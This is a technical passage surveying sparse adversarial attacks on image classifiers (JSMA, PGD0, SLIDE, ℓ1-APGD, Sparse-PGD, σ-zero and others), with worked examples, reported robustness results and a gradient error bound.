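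The drawback is the number of pairs the attack has to search at every step. A digit image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs. If the attack treats every colour value as a separate coordinate, a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million and an ImageNet image about 11.3 billion. Papernot and colleagues found that building the saliency map was already the most computationally intensive part of their attack on digits. Serban and colleagues describe the computation needed for large images as an important limitation. Searching for groups of three or more would relax the conditions further, but the number of combinations would grow even faster.

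The full attack on digits repeats four steps:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
2. Find the pair with the highest saliency among the pixels still available.
3. Raise both pixels by 1, which makes them white, and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network outputs the target class, if no pixels remain, or if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels.

The step of 1 covers the entire range from black to white. Papernot and colleagues chose it because smaller steps increased the number of pixels the attack had to change. A white pixel can't be raised further, so removing it from the candidates also shrinks the search. However, the attack never reverses a change, so a pixel that turns out to be useless stays in the set of changed pixels.

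The saliency formula doesn't account for how much brighter a pixel can get. This does little harm on handwritten digits, because most of the image is black and can be brightened through the full range. But the search starts with all 784 pixels, including any that are already white, and choosing a white pixel has no effect.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a small convolutional network based on LeNet, an early design for reading digits. They took 30,000 images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits. JSMA could change at most 14.5% of an image's pixels, or 56 pairs. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.10% reached the target class. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

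Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, although the successful attacks changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62% on average). Other digits were hard to turn into a 1 or a 7, and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9. For each combination of original and target digit, the average share of pixel pairs that met the saliency map's sign conditions before any pixels were changed was a good guide to how difficult the attack would be.

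A change to 32 white or black pixels is visible, so Papernot and colleagues also asked people to read the altered digits. Participants read 95.3% of the original digits correctly, and about 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels. When it had changed more, they read 71% correctly.

These results show that a gradient ranking such as JSMA's can find small supports on a simple task, though not necessarily the smallest ones. The 11-pixel attack by Shamir and colleagues changed about a third as many pixels, but its pixel values could fall outside the valid range.

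### What replaced JSMA

Some later work adjusted the saliency map. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) describes four variants, which either raise or lower pixels and use either scores or probabilities. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) multiplies each derivative by the probability of its class. Without this weighting, a class's derivative counts fully in β even when its probability is almost zero and can barely fall further. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of −10 for a class with a probability of 0.001, and another has a derivative of −4 for a class with a probability of 0.5. If their other derivatives are equal, JSMA ranks the first pixel higher. Weighting changes the effects to −0.01 and −2, so the second pixel ranks higher. In the paper's preliminary figures, the weighted version converges faster than JSMA.

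Other attacks do not use the pair search. According to *AutoAdversary* (2022), the ℓ0 attack by Carlini and Wagner starts with a perturbation of small ℓ2 size and repeatedly excludes the least important pixels, judged by their gradients and by how much they have changed. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) replaces the ℓ0 problem with an ℓ1 problem and uses the shape of the boundary between classes to choose pixels, which makes the attack fast enough for large images. *GreedyFool* (2020) again uses a simple gradient ranking, combined with a map of where changes are least visible. It adds pixels until the attack succeeds, then removes as many as it can.

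JSMA is no longer a serious test of a modern classifier. The current standard for attacks limited to a set number of pixels is sparse-AutoAttack. It combines two versions of Sparse-PGD, which jointly optimises which pixels to change and by how much, with a random search that uses no gradient.

### Attribution scores

Saliency maps began as a way to visualise what a network responds to. Attribution methods serve the same purpose by dividing the network's output among its input coordinates. An attack could rank pixels by these attributions instead of by the raw gradient.

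A well-known example is integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often completely black, and averages the gradient along the straight line to the actual image. Applied to the margin, the attribution of coordinate $i$ is

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + s(x-x')\big)\,ds .$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the margins of the two images. Averaging is useful because the gradient at a single image contains no information about units that switch further away, but it takes more computation, since it needs a separate gradient at every point sampled along the line.

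But an attribution measures what a pixel's present value contributes, while choosing pixels to attack requires knowing what a different value would do. With a black baseline, every black pixel has an attribution of zero, even if turning it white would cause an error. If the margin is linear, $a_i$ is $g_i x_i$, the drop in the margin from turning the coordinate black. For the three pixels in the first table, the attributions are −8.1 for A, −6.0 for B and 5.4 for C. C's attribution matches its gradient times room because the attack would darken C. Ranking by magnitude would put A first, although the attack can lower the margin by only 0.9 there. With a white baseline, A's attribution would be 0.9, the correct figure for lightening it.

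The line from the baseline also changes every pixel at once, while a few-point attack leaves almost the whole image unchanged. For a non-linear network, the gradient averaged along that line may therefore be no better a guide than the gradient at the image itself. A fair comparison would give both rankings the same budget and the same rule for setting the new values.

### Fixed and recomputed orders

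JSMA and GreedyFool both compute a new gradient after each change. Ranking all the pixels once, at the clean image, and working down the list takes less computation. The two approaches would give the same ranking for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but a neural network's gradient changes with the image, so the original ranking becomes outdated.

Consider three black pixels with values $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose the margin is

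$$m = 1 + 3\,\text{ReLU}(0.9 - a - 0.9b) - 2c .$$

At the clean image, the margin is 3.7 and its derivatives with respect to $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −3, −2.7 and −2. An attack that ranks the pixels only once therefore changes $a$, then $b$, then $c$. Turning $a$ white lowers the margin to 1 and switches the unit off. Turning $b$ white then has no effect, because it acts through the same unit, so the attack succeeds only when it changes $c$, which lowers the margin to −1. If the attack recomputes the gradient after changing $a$, the derivative for $b$ is zero, so it changes $c$ next and succeeds with two pixels.

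A ranking can also become outdated because the highest-scoring wrong class changes. If changing the first few pixels lowers the dog's score along with the cat's, the frog may become the highest-scoring wrong class. The rest of the list still ranks pixels by how much they raise the dog's score.

Computing a new order takes about as much computation as three forward passes. An attack with a budget of 20 pixels that changes one pixel at a time would therefore need about 60 passes for ordering, which is very little compared with the thousands of steps that modern attacks take. The case for a fixed order is stronger when the attacker can't compute the target's gradient and has to use another model's instead.

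### GreedyPixel

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, designed an attack for this situation. The attacker has only black-box access to the target model, but full access to a surrogate, a separate model trained for the same task. The attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's margin at the clean image.
2. Add up the gradient magnitudes over each pixel's colours and sort the pixels, largest first.
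3. Take the next pixel and try every combination of raising or lowering its three colours by the cap ε. This takes $2^3 = 8$ runs of the target model.
4. Keep the best combination if it lowers the target's margin, and otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
5. Continue until the margin falls below zero or the runs are used up. After the last pixel, start again from the top.

GreedyPixel uses the surrogate's gradient only to order the points, and uses the target's actual scores to choose the colours and decide whether to keep a change. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, it would reject $b$ because changing it does not lower the margin. A stale order therefore wastes eight runs but does not add a useless point to the support.

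Summing the magnitudes is the right choice under a small cap. Wang and colleagues argue that this order gives the greatest reduction at every step if the surrogate is the target itself. That is true of the predicted reduction at the first step, but after that it holds only as long as the gradient stays the same. They also state that once the attack has visited every pixel, no change to a single pixel can lower the margin further. This may not hold either, because a later change can make a different colour better for an earlier pixel. To establish it, the attack would have to make a complete pass without changing anything.

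With a cap of 4/255 and at most 20,000 runs, GreedyPixel fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on every image the classifier had labelled correctly, using 1,997 runs on average. At eight runs per pixel, it visited about 250 of the 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, 20,000 runs cover 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, and the success rate against a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, was 60.0%. Raising the limit to 400,000 runs increased the success rate to 99.9%. Without the 4/255 cap, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 980 runs, or about 120 pixel visits.

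These figures reflect both the ranking and the search over colours. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with the points in random order.

| Source of the order | CIFAR-10: average runs | ImageNet: success rate within 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradient | 1,510 | 86.1% |
| Surrogate's gradient | 1,997 to 2,052 | 57.6% to 60.0% |
| Random order | 2,220 | 54.9% |

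The target's gradient is clearly useful, especially on ImageNet, where the attack can visit only a small part of the image. A surrogate's gradient is only slightly better than a random order, so most of the black-box attack's success comes from trying colours on the target. All these runs used the 4/255 cap, under which the linear approximation is most likely to be accurate, so they provide little evidence about rankings for changes from black to white. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, GreedyPixel is far weaker than current attacks when the number of changed pixels is strictly limited and there is no cap.

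Wang and colleagues also tried recomputing the order every 100 pixel visits and returning to the top of the new list. On CIFAR-10, with the target's own gradient, this succeeded on 97.4% of images, compared with 100% for the fixed order. The gap may come from the restarts rather than the fresh rankings, because restarting every 100 visits keeps the attack from working its way down the list, while the fixed order eventually reaches every pixel.

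A better comparison is with a version that ranked the pixels once and kept cycling through the top 10%, or about 102 pixels. It succeeded on 50.3% of images, so recomputing a short list nearly doubled the success rate. Part of that gain may come from changing more pixels in total, since each new list can bring in new ones. Recomputing helped much less when the gradient came from a surrogate model, raising the success rate from 29.9% to 40.0%.

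## Revising the selection while the attack runs

Recomputing the ranking helps an attack choose its next pixel, but it does nothing about pixels already chosen. Suppose an attack may change two of three black pixels with values $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the margin is

$$m = 2 - a - 0.6b - 0.5c - 2\,\text{ReLU}(b + c - 0.9).$$

At the clean image the derivatives are −1, −0.6 and −0.5. A greedy attack turns $a$ white, recomputes the gradient and turns $b$ white, which uses up the budget and leaves a margin of 0.2. Turning $b$ and $c$ white instead would bring the margin down to −1.3, because they reinforce each other through the ReLU unit. The greedy attack misses this pair because its first step takes $a$, the best pixel on its own.

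Once $b$ is white, the unit is active and the derivative for $c$ is −2.5, so the gradient now clearly favours $c$. But the attack has to drop $a$ to select $c$, which raises the margin from 0.2 to 1.2. The margin returns to 0.2 only when $c$ reaches 0.4, and it falls below zero only when $c$ passes 0.48. An attack that moves in small steps therefore has to pass through higher margins before it reaches a lower one.

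The geometric reason is that the set of perturbations with at most $k$ changed points is not convex. In a convex set, the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. If $k = 2$, changing pixels $a$ and $b$ fully is allowed, and so is changing $b$ and $c$ fully, but the perturbation halfway between them changes all three pixels. Limits on the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size define convex sets, so an attack under those limits can move gradually from any allowed perturbation to any other. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, note that finding the perturbation with the smallest ℓ0 size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the input grows. All the attacks below are therefore approximations.

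One way around the obstacle is to select more pixels than necessary and then remove some. In the example, an attack could add $c$ as a third pixel and then remove $a$ if it is no longer needed. *GreedyFool* works this way. Its map of the least visible changes comes from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Removing pixels at the end can undo a bad early choice, but it gives no control over the final number of pixels. Zhong and Liu report that reducing GreedyFool's perturbations to a fixed number of pixels makes them much weaker.

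### PGD0: move everything, keep k pixels

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual attack under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. It takes a step that raises the loss and then projects, which means moving to the nearest perturbation within the limit. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it to a limit on the number of pixels and called the result PGD0. Each iteration computes

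$$z = x^{(t)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1}, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = P_k(z),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\eta$ is the total change attempted in one step and $P_k$ is the projection. The step is dense, since it moves every coordinate in proportion to its derivative.

The projection is exact even though the set is not convex, because the pixels can be treated one at a time:

1. Clip every coordinate of $z$ to the valid range, giving $\bar z$.
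2. Compute each pixel's gain, $\phi_i = \sum_c (z_{ic}-x_{ic})^2 - \sum_c (z_{ic}-\bar z_{ic})^2$, where $x$ is the original image and $c$ runs over the colours. The gain is the reduction in squared distance to $z$ from changing the pixel rather than leaving it alone.
3. Keep the k pixels with the largest gains and return all others to their original values.

Here is one step for six greyscale pixels, with a budget of two pixels and $\eta = 2.4$. The derivatives are of the loss, so the attack moves in the direction of their signs.

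| Pixel | Original value | Derivative | Dense step | Change after clipping | Gain | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

Pixel 1 has the largest derivative but is dropped from the selection because it is already almost white. If a step would move a greyscale pixel by $u$ but the pixel has only $r$ of room, the gain is $r(2u - r)$. For very long steps this is close to $2ur$, so the first projection ranks pixels by derivative times room, whereas it ranks them by derivative alone when the steps are short enough to stay inside the range.

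A weakness of PGD0 is that it resets rejected pixels to their original values, while selected pixels keep their accumulated changes. A rejected pixel can therefore replace a selected one only if a single step gives it the larger gain. In the earlier example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are white and the attack follows the margin. A step that tries to raise $a$ by another 0.1 and $c$ by 0.25 gives $a$ a gain of 1.2 and $c$ a gain of about 0.06, so $c$ returns to black. The same thing happens at every later step. If the step is ten times longer, the gains are 3 for $a$ and 4 for $c$, and the attack switches to the right pair.

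Researchers use long steps in practice. On CIFAR-10, *Sparse-RS* (2020), which introduced a gradient-free random-search attack, ran PGD0 with $\eta$ equal to half the number of coordinates, so that the attempted move at every step averaged half the range per coordinate. The drawback is that such steps rely on the gradient far from the point where the attack computed it.

In 2019 PGD0 was attractive mainly for its speed. In a CIFAR-10 timing test, it took 0.19 seconds per image for one budget, compared with 3.6 seconds for CornerSearch, a gradient-free attack from the same paper that tests extreme colours pixel by pixel and combines the promising ones at random. In a separate test against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of ten pixels, PGD0 left 7.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 2.2% for CornerSearch and 57.0% for SparseFool. PGD0 did less well on larger images.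 With 100 pixels on a simplified version of ImageNet, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch. It also needs a separate run for every budget because it doesn't search for a support smaller than the one allowed.

### SLIDE: several coordinates at a time

Replacing the limit on the number of points with an ℓ1 limit makes the problem convex. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, an ℓ1 limit of 2 lets the attack lower $a$ while raising $c$ by the same amount. If it shifts $t$ from $a$ to $c$, the margin is $0.2 - 1.5t$, which falls from the start, so there is no longer a barrier between the two supports. But the margin reaches zero at $t = 0.13$, when all three pixels differ from the original, so the attack succeeds within its ℓ1 limit without finding a two-pixel solution.

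An ℓ1 attack still needs a rule for its steps. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found it far too slow to move only the coordinate with the largest derivative, and designed SLIDE, short for Sparse ℓ1 Descent, to move many coordinates at once. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss and $P_q(|g|)$ for the q-th percentile of its magnitudes, the direction is

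$$e_i = \begin{cases}\text{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| \ge P_q(|g|),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \gamma\,e/\|e\|_1\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the total length of the step and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the ℓ1 limit. At the 99th percentile, a step moves about 31 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, all by the same amount. SLIDE skips any coordinate that is already at the end of its range and would have to move further out.

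If the total change exceeds the limit, the projection subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from the magnitude of every change. It sets any change smaller than $\lambda$ to zero, which removes that coordinate from the support. If the steps stop increasing the change at a coordinate, successive projections gradually return that coordinate to its original value, whereas PGD0 resets a rejected pixel all at once.

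Here is a SLIDE step on the same six pixels, with the percentile set to select the top half, $\gamma = 1.5$ and an ℓ1 limit of 0.9.

| Pixel | Derivative | Step | After the ℓ1 projection | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SLIDE keeps pixel 1 because it selects pixels by their derivatives and checks only whether each one can move at all. PGD0 drops pixel 1 because its selection also depends on how far a pixel can move. The PGD0 step changes two pixels by different amounts, for a total change of 0.9 and a predicted rise in the loss of 4.6. SLIDE changes three pixels, for a predicted rise of 3.8. Clipping reduces its total change to 0.7, so part of its budget goes unused.

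Tramèr and Boneh found that SLIDE raised the loss on undefended networks much faster than the one-coordinate version of PGD. It also did about as well as the slower elastic-net attack. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ1 limit of about 7.8, a model trained against ℓ1 perturbations correctly classified 66.6% of images under either attack. A model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations correctly classified 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under the elastic-net attack.

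SLIDE did badly on a handwritten-digit network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. It left 66.9% of images correctly classified, while the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradient, left 15.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3. A black pixel then has a derivative of nearly zero even if turning it white would cause an error, so SLIDE is unlikely to select it.

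A more general weakness is that the user must fix the percentile in advance. Croce and Hein found that moving 1% of the coordinates worked best on average on CIFAR-10, but that the best value differed between classifiers.

### ℓ1-APGD: adapting the step and the projection

Croce and Hein addressed both the fixed percentile and the wasted budget in their 2021 attack, ℓ1-APGD. Earlier attacks projected onto the ℓ1 limit first and clipped to the valid range afterwards. The new attack projects onto both limits together. If a step tries to change coordinate $i$ by $u_i$ in total and the coordinate has $r_i$ of room, its final change has the magnitude

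$$\max\{0,\ \min(|u_i| - \lambda,\ r_i)\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the magnitudes add up to the limit, or set to zero if clipping alone already meets it.

In the six-pixel example, the step was 0.5 in each of the first three pixels. Pixel 1 can change by only 0.1, which leaves 0.8 for the other two, so $\lambda$ is 0.1 instead of 0.2 and the changes are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.4. These changes use the full budget of 0.9, and the predicted rise in the loss is 4.8 instead of 3.8. Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection never uses less of the ℓ1 budget than the two-stage version. The exact projection's computing time grows no faster with image size than the ordinary ℓ1 projection's.

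Each step has the same form as in SLIDE, but the number of coordinates it moves changes during the attack, so that early steps explore widely and later ones refine a small set of coordinates. At first, each step moves a fifth of all coordinates, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets this number to two-thirds of the number of coordinates changed by the highest-loss perturbation so far. For example, if that perturbation changes 450 coordinates, the next steps each move 300.

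The attack also adjusts the step length at these checks, starting from the ℓ1 limit. If the number of coordinates per step has fallen by no more than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the limit. If the number has fallen by more than 5%, the attack resets the step length to the ℓ1 limit and restarts from the best perturbation. The support can therefore still change substantially as it shrinks.

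A further variant runs the first 30% of its iterations with three times the allowed ℓ1 size, the next 30% with twice the allowed size and the last 40% with the actual limit, projecting the perturbation onto the smaller set at each change. The best perturbations tend to lie on the edges of the allowed set, where a search can take a long time to find them. They lie in the interior of a larger set, where they are easier to reach.

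With an ℓ1 limit of 12 and 100 iterations on CIFAR-10, ℓ1-APGD was the strongest attack on 11 of 12 models. It left 13.1% of images correctly classified on a model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, compared with 19.7% for SLIDE, and 37.1% on one trained against ℓ2 perturbations, compared with 48.8%. The exception was a model known to mask its gradients, since adapting the steps does not help when the gradients are misleading. On that model, ℓ1-APGD left 41.4% correctly classified, SLIDE 33.3% and a random search without gradients 20.2%.

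An ℓ1 attack also limits the total absolute change to the input rather than the number of points changed. Zhong and Liu cite evidence that the ensemble built around ℓ1-APGD succeeds partly by finding non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses, so a lower robust accuracy under an ℓ1 limit does not necessarily mean that the attack has found better pixels.

SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, uses the ℓ1 size differently, looking for the smallest total change that causes an error. It finds a nearby point on the boundary between two classes and approximates the boundary there with a flat surface. It then moves the image to this surface by changing coordinates in order of their derivatives, largest first. It takes these derivatives at the boundary point rather than at the clean image. If the network still classifies the new image correctly, SparseFool repeats the procedure from that image.

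According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), SparseFool produced perturbations of handwritten digits that were 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's and ran 4.7 times faster. On ImageNet, it changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels, or about 105 of 50,176, and took seven seconds per image. These supports were small for their time but not minimal. On the simplified ImageNet, Croce and Hein measured a median of 101 pixels for SparseFool and 50 for CornerSearch, although CornerSearch failed on about 7% of the images.

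### Learning a mask

Another approach separates where to change the image from how to change it. It writes the perturbation as a set of values multiplied by a mask, which is 1 for selected pixels and 0 for the rest. *SAIF* (2022) optimises both parts with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, the algorithm finds the member of the allowed set that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. Because the set is convex, this move stays inside it and no projection is needed. When the mask's entries must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k, the best member is the mask that selects the k pixels with the most favourable derivatives.

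*SAIF* gives this caution as a reason for using the algorithm, but it may also be a weakness. Tramèr and Boneh found that an earlier Frank–Wolfe attack under an ℓ1 limit performed poorly. They suspected the cause was its shrinking step sizes, which give the first few steps too much influence. Zhong and Liu likewise report that SAIF gets stuck and performs poorly on adversarially trained models.

Zhong and Liu's own attack, Sparse-PGD, keeps the split into values and mask but gives every pixel a continuous score $s_i$. Each iteration works as follows:

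1. Select the k pixels with the highest scores.
2. Apply the stored values $p_{ic}$ at those pixels and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the perturbation.
3. Move the stored values by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them so that the changed pixels stay in the valid range.
4. Raise or lower each score in proportion to $w_i \sum_c p_{ic}\,\partial L/\partial \delta_{ic}$.

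Here $w_i$ is the slope of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps the score to a number between 0 and 1. The sum is the predicted change in the loss from inserting pixel $i$ with its stored colour. Selecting the top k has no useful derivative, because a small change in a score normally does not change the selection. The attack therefore ignores the selection when computing the scores' derivatives.

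Unlike PGD0, Sparse-PGD keeps values for the pixels it leaves out. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, suppose that $a$ and $b$ are selected and that the stored value for $c$ is a full change to white. If the attack follows the margin and the sigmoid slopes are equal, the score of $c$ rises 2.5 times as fast as that of $a$. Eventually $c$ overtakes $a$ and enters the image at full strength. The attack therefore jumps from one support to the other without passing through the bad perturbations between them.

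This works only if the stored value is good. Suppose a pixel outside the mask has a stored change of +0.4, but the derivative of the loss is −2, so making the pixel darker would raise the loss. The product of the two is −0.8, so the pixel's score falls even though a different colour would make it useful. Zhong and Liu offer two versions of the value update, which handle this case differently. The projected version updates only the values of selected pixels, so the stored change stays at +0.4. The unprojected version updates every value, so with steps of 0.1 the stored change reaches −0.1 after five steps. The product is then +0.2, and the score starts to rise.

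The projected version mainly improves the current support, while the unprojected version prepares possible replacements. But the derivatives for those replacements are valid only for small changes, and a replacement enters the image all at once. Zhong and Liu found that the two versions complement each other, so sparse-AutoAttack includes both.

Both can still get stuck, because the mask changes only when the order of the scores changes. If the attack has not succeeded and the mask has stayed the same for three iterations, Sparse-PGD replaces all scores with random ones but keeps the stored values.

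Zhong and Liu tested the attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set with a budget of 20 pixels. The table shows the percentage of images that remained correctly classified.

| Model | No attack | SparseFool | PGD0 | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ perturbations | 92.4 | 49.4 | 26.9 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 15.1 |
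| Trained against ℓ2 perturbations | 95.2 | 59.2 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Trained with ℓ1-APGD | 80.7 | 65.4 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Trained with PGD0 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 67.9 | 27.3 | 37.9 |

PGD0 and Sparse-PGD perform almost equally well against the ordinary model, but their results differ more against the robust models. On the model trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations, PGD0 left more than twice as many images correctly classified as either version of Sparse-PGD did. SparseFool's figures are less informative because it is not designed to perturb a fixed number of pixels.

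On the model in the last row, Sparse-PGD was less effective than Sparse-RS. Its stronger version left 27.3% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, which uses no gradient, left 4.9%. Training against PGD0 had apparently made the gradient poor at locating the remaining perturbations. On most other models, Sparse-PGD needs few enough iterations that Zhong and Liu could also use it for adversarial training, with 20 iterations per image.

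### σ-zero: a smooth count

PGD0 and Sparse-PGD need a budget in advance. σ-zero looks for the smallest support that causes an error, and a single run therefore gives an answer for every budget. The obstacle is that the ℓ0 size is useless for gradient descent. A change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 1, so shrinking a change has no effect on the count until it reaches exactly zero. Cinà and colleagues replace the count with

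$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

Each term is close to 1 for a large change and falls smoothly to 0 as the change disappears.

| Change to one coordinate | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

This works better than an ℓ1 penalty because of the slopes. An ℓ1 penalty pushes every non-zero change towards zero equally hard, while the smooth count hardly affects large changes and pushes hard on small ones, which can be removed with the least harm to the attack.

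σ-zero minimises the sum of two terms. One is the smooth count divided by the number of coordinates. The other is the margin plus 1 while the classifier is correct, and zero once it is wrong. As long as the image is correctly classified, the gradient of the margin drives the perturbation towards an error. After that only the count has a gradient, so the attack removes changes until the classifier is correct again, and the cycle repeats.

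The smooth count alone does not produce a sparse perturbation. Its slope vanishes as a change approaches zero, so changes become tiny but do not disappear. When Cinà and colleagues removed the other components, the attack changed every coordinate. They therefore added a threshold $\tau$. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the sum and divide it by its largest magnitude.
2. Move against this gradient with step size $\eta$, which starts at 1 and decreases over the run, and clip to the valid range.
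3. Set every change smaller than $\tau$ to zero.
4. Raise $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$ if the image is misclassified, and lower it by the same amount if not.
5. Save the perturbation if it causes an error with fewer changes than the best so far.

The threshold starts at 0.3. Suppose the margin's derivatives for the same six pixels keep their magnitudes but have opposite signs. Dividing them by the largest magnitude gives attempted changes of 1, −0.75, 0.5, −0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. The valid range cuts the first two to 0.1 and −0.5. The threshold then removes pixels 1, 5 and 6, leaving changes to pixels 2, 3 and 4. The number of pixels changed depends on how quickly the derivatives fall off and how far each pixel can move within the valid range, so it doesn't have to be specified in advance.

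A coordinate that falls below the threshold $\tau$ loses its accumulated perturbation, much as a rejected pixel does in PGD0, and can return only if a single step carries it past $\tau$. No step moves a coordinate by more than $\eta$, so whenever $\eta$ is smaller than $\tau$, the support can shrink but cannot gain new members. Lowering $\tau$ after a failure makes it easier for coordinates to enter the support, but this effect weakens as the run goes on.

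Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other attacks that minimise the number of changed coordinates, in tests with 1,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, σ-zero changed a median of 11 coordinates. The closest competitor, which has to start from an image that is already misclassified, changed 16. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the medians were 5 for σ-zero and 7 for the competitor, but σ-zero took 1.2 seconds per image while the competitor took 232.

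The σ-zero paper also compares its attack with fixed-budget attacks by the percentage of CIFAR-10 images misclassified with at most 24 changed coordinates.

| Model trained against | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ perturbations | 38.2 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 77.1 |
| ℓ2 perturbations | 32.4 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 75.1 |
| ℓ1 perturbations, with ℓ1-APGD | 23.0 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 38.7 |
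| ℓ1 perturbations, with a later method | 34.4 | 50.4 | 55.9 | 55.7 |

The advantage is large on the first two models and almost gone on the models trained against ℓ1 perturbations. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero wins in 17 of 18 configurations, all except the last row. However, their figures also show Sparse-RS slightly ahead on one digit classifier at this budget.

These results cannot be ranked together with Zhong and Liu's because one set uses a pixel budget and the other a coordinate budget. Under a pixel budget, changing all three colours of a pixel counts as one change, whereas a coordinate budget counts each colour separately, so an attack does better to change only the red value when the other two contribute little. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reported a new comparison of the attacks in 2026.

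## How far the gradient ranking can be trusted

PGD0, Sparse-PGD and σ-zero revise their selection as they run, but they still predict a pixel's effect from its derivative at the current image. This prediction may be poor because the pixel can then change all the way from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a bound on the error, measures how accurate these predictions are on 17 image classifiers, and uses the results to design a new attack.

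### A bound for one pixel

The error bound for the linear approximation, half the curvature times the squared ℓ2 size of the change, also applies to a single pixel. Suppose an attack changes only pixel $i$, by an amount $v$ with one value per colour. If the pixel's derivatives change by at most $\lambda_i$ per unit of distance, then

$$\Big|\Delta m - \sum_c g_{ic}v_c\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\lambda_i\,\|v\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\lambda_i\,C,$$

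where $\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin, the sum is the change that the gradient predicts, $\|v\|$ is the Euclidean length of the colour change and $C$ is the number of colours. The last step holds because no colour value can change by more than 1. The constant $\lambda_i$ measures the local curvature, which is zero for a linear classifier.

With three colours and $\lambda_i = 2$, the error can be as large as 3. If the gradient predicts that changing a pixel will lower the margin by 1, the true effect could range from a fall of 4 to a rise of 2. The bound guarantees a fall only if the predicted fall is more than 3, and it guarantees that two such pixels are ranked correctly only if their predictions differ by more than 6.

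A small cap on the perturbation makes the gradient much more reliable. Capping the change to each colour value at 4/255 shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of about 4,000, but shrinks the predicted effect by a factor of at most 64. This helps explain why the target's own gradient gave GreedyPixel a useful pixel order under that cap.

The bound can't show how often predictions fail in practice. The paper does not estimate $\lambda_i$, and the smoothness assumption holds only within regions where no ReLU unit switches, because the network's derivatives jump at the boundaries. The paper instead tests the predictions directly.

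### Adding and removing pixels

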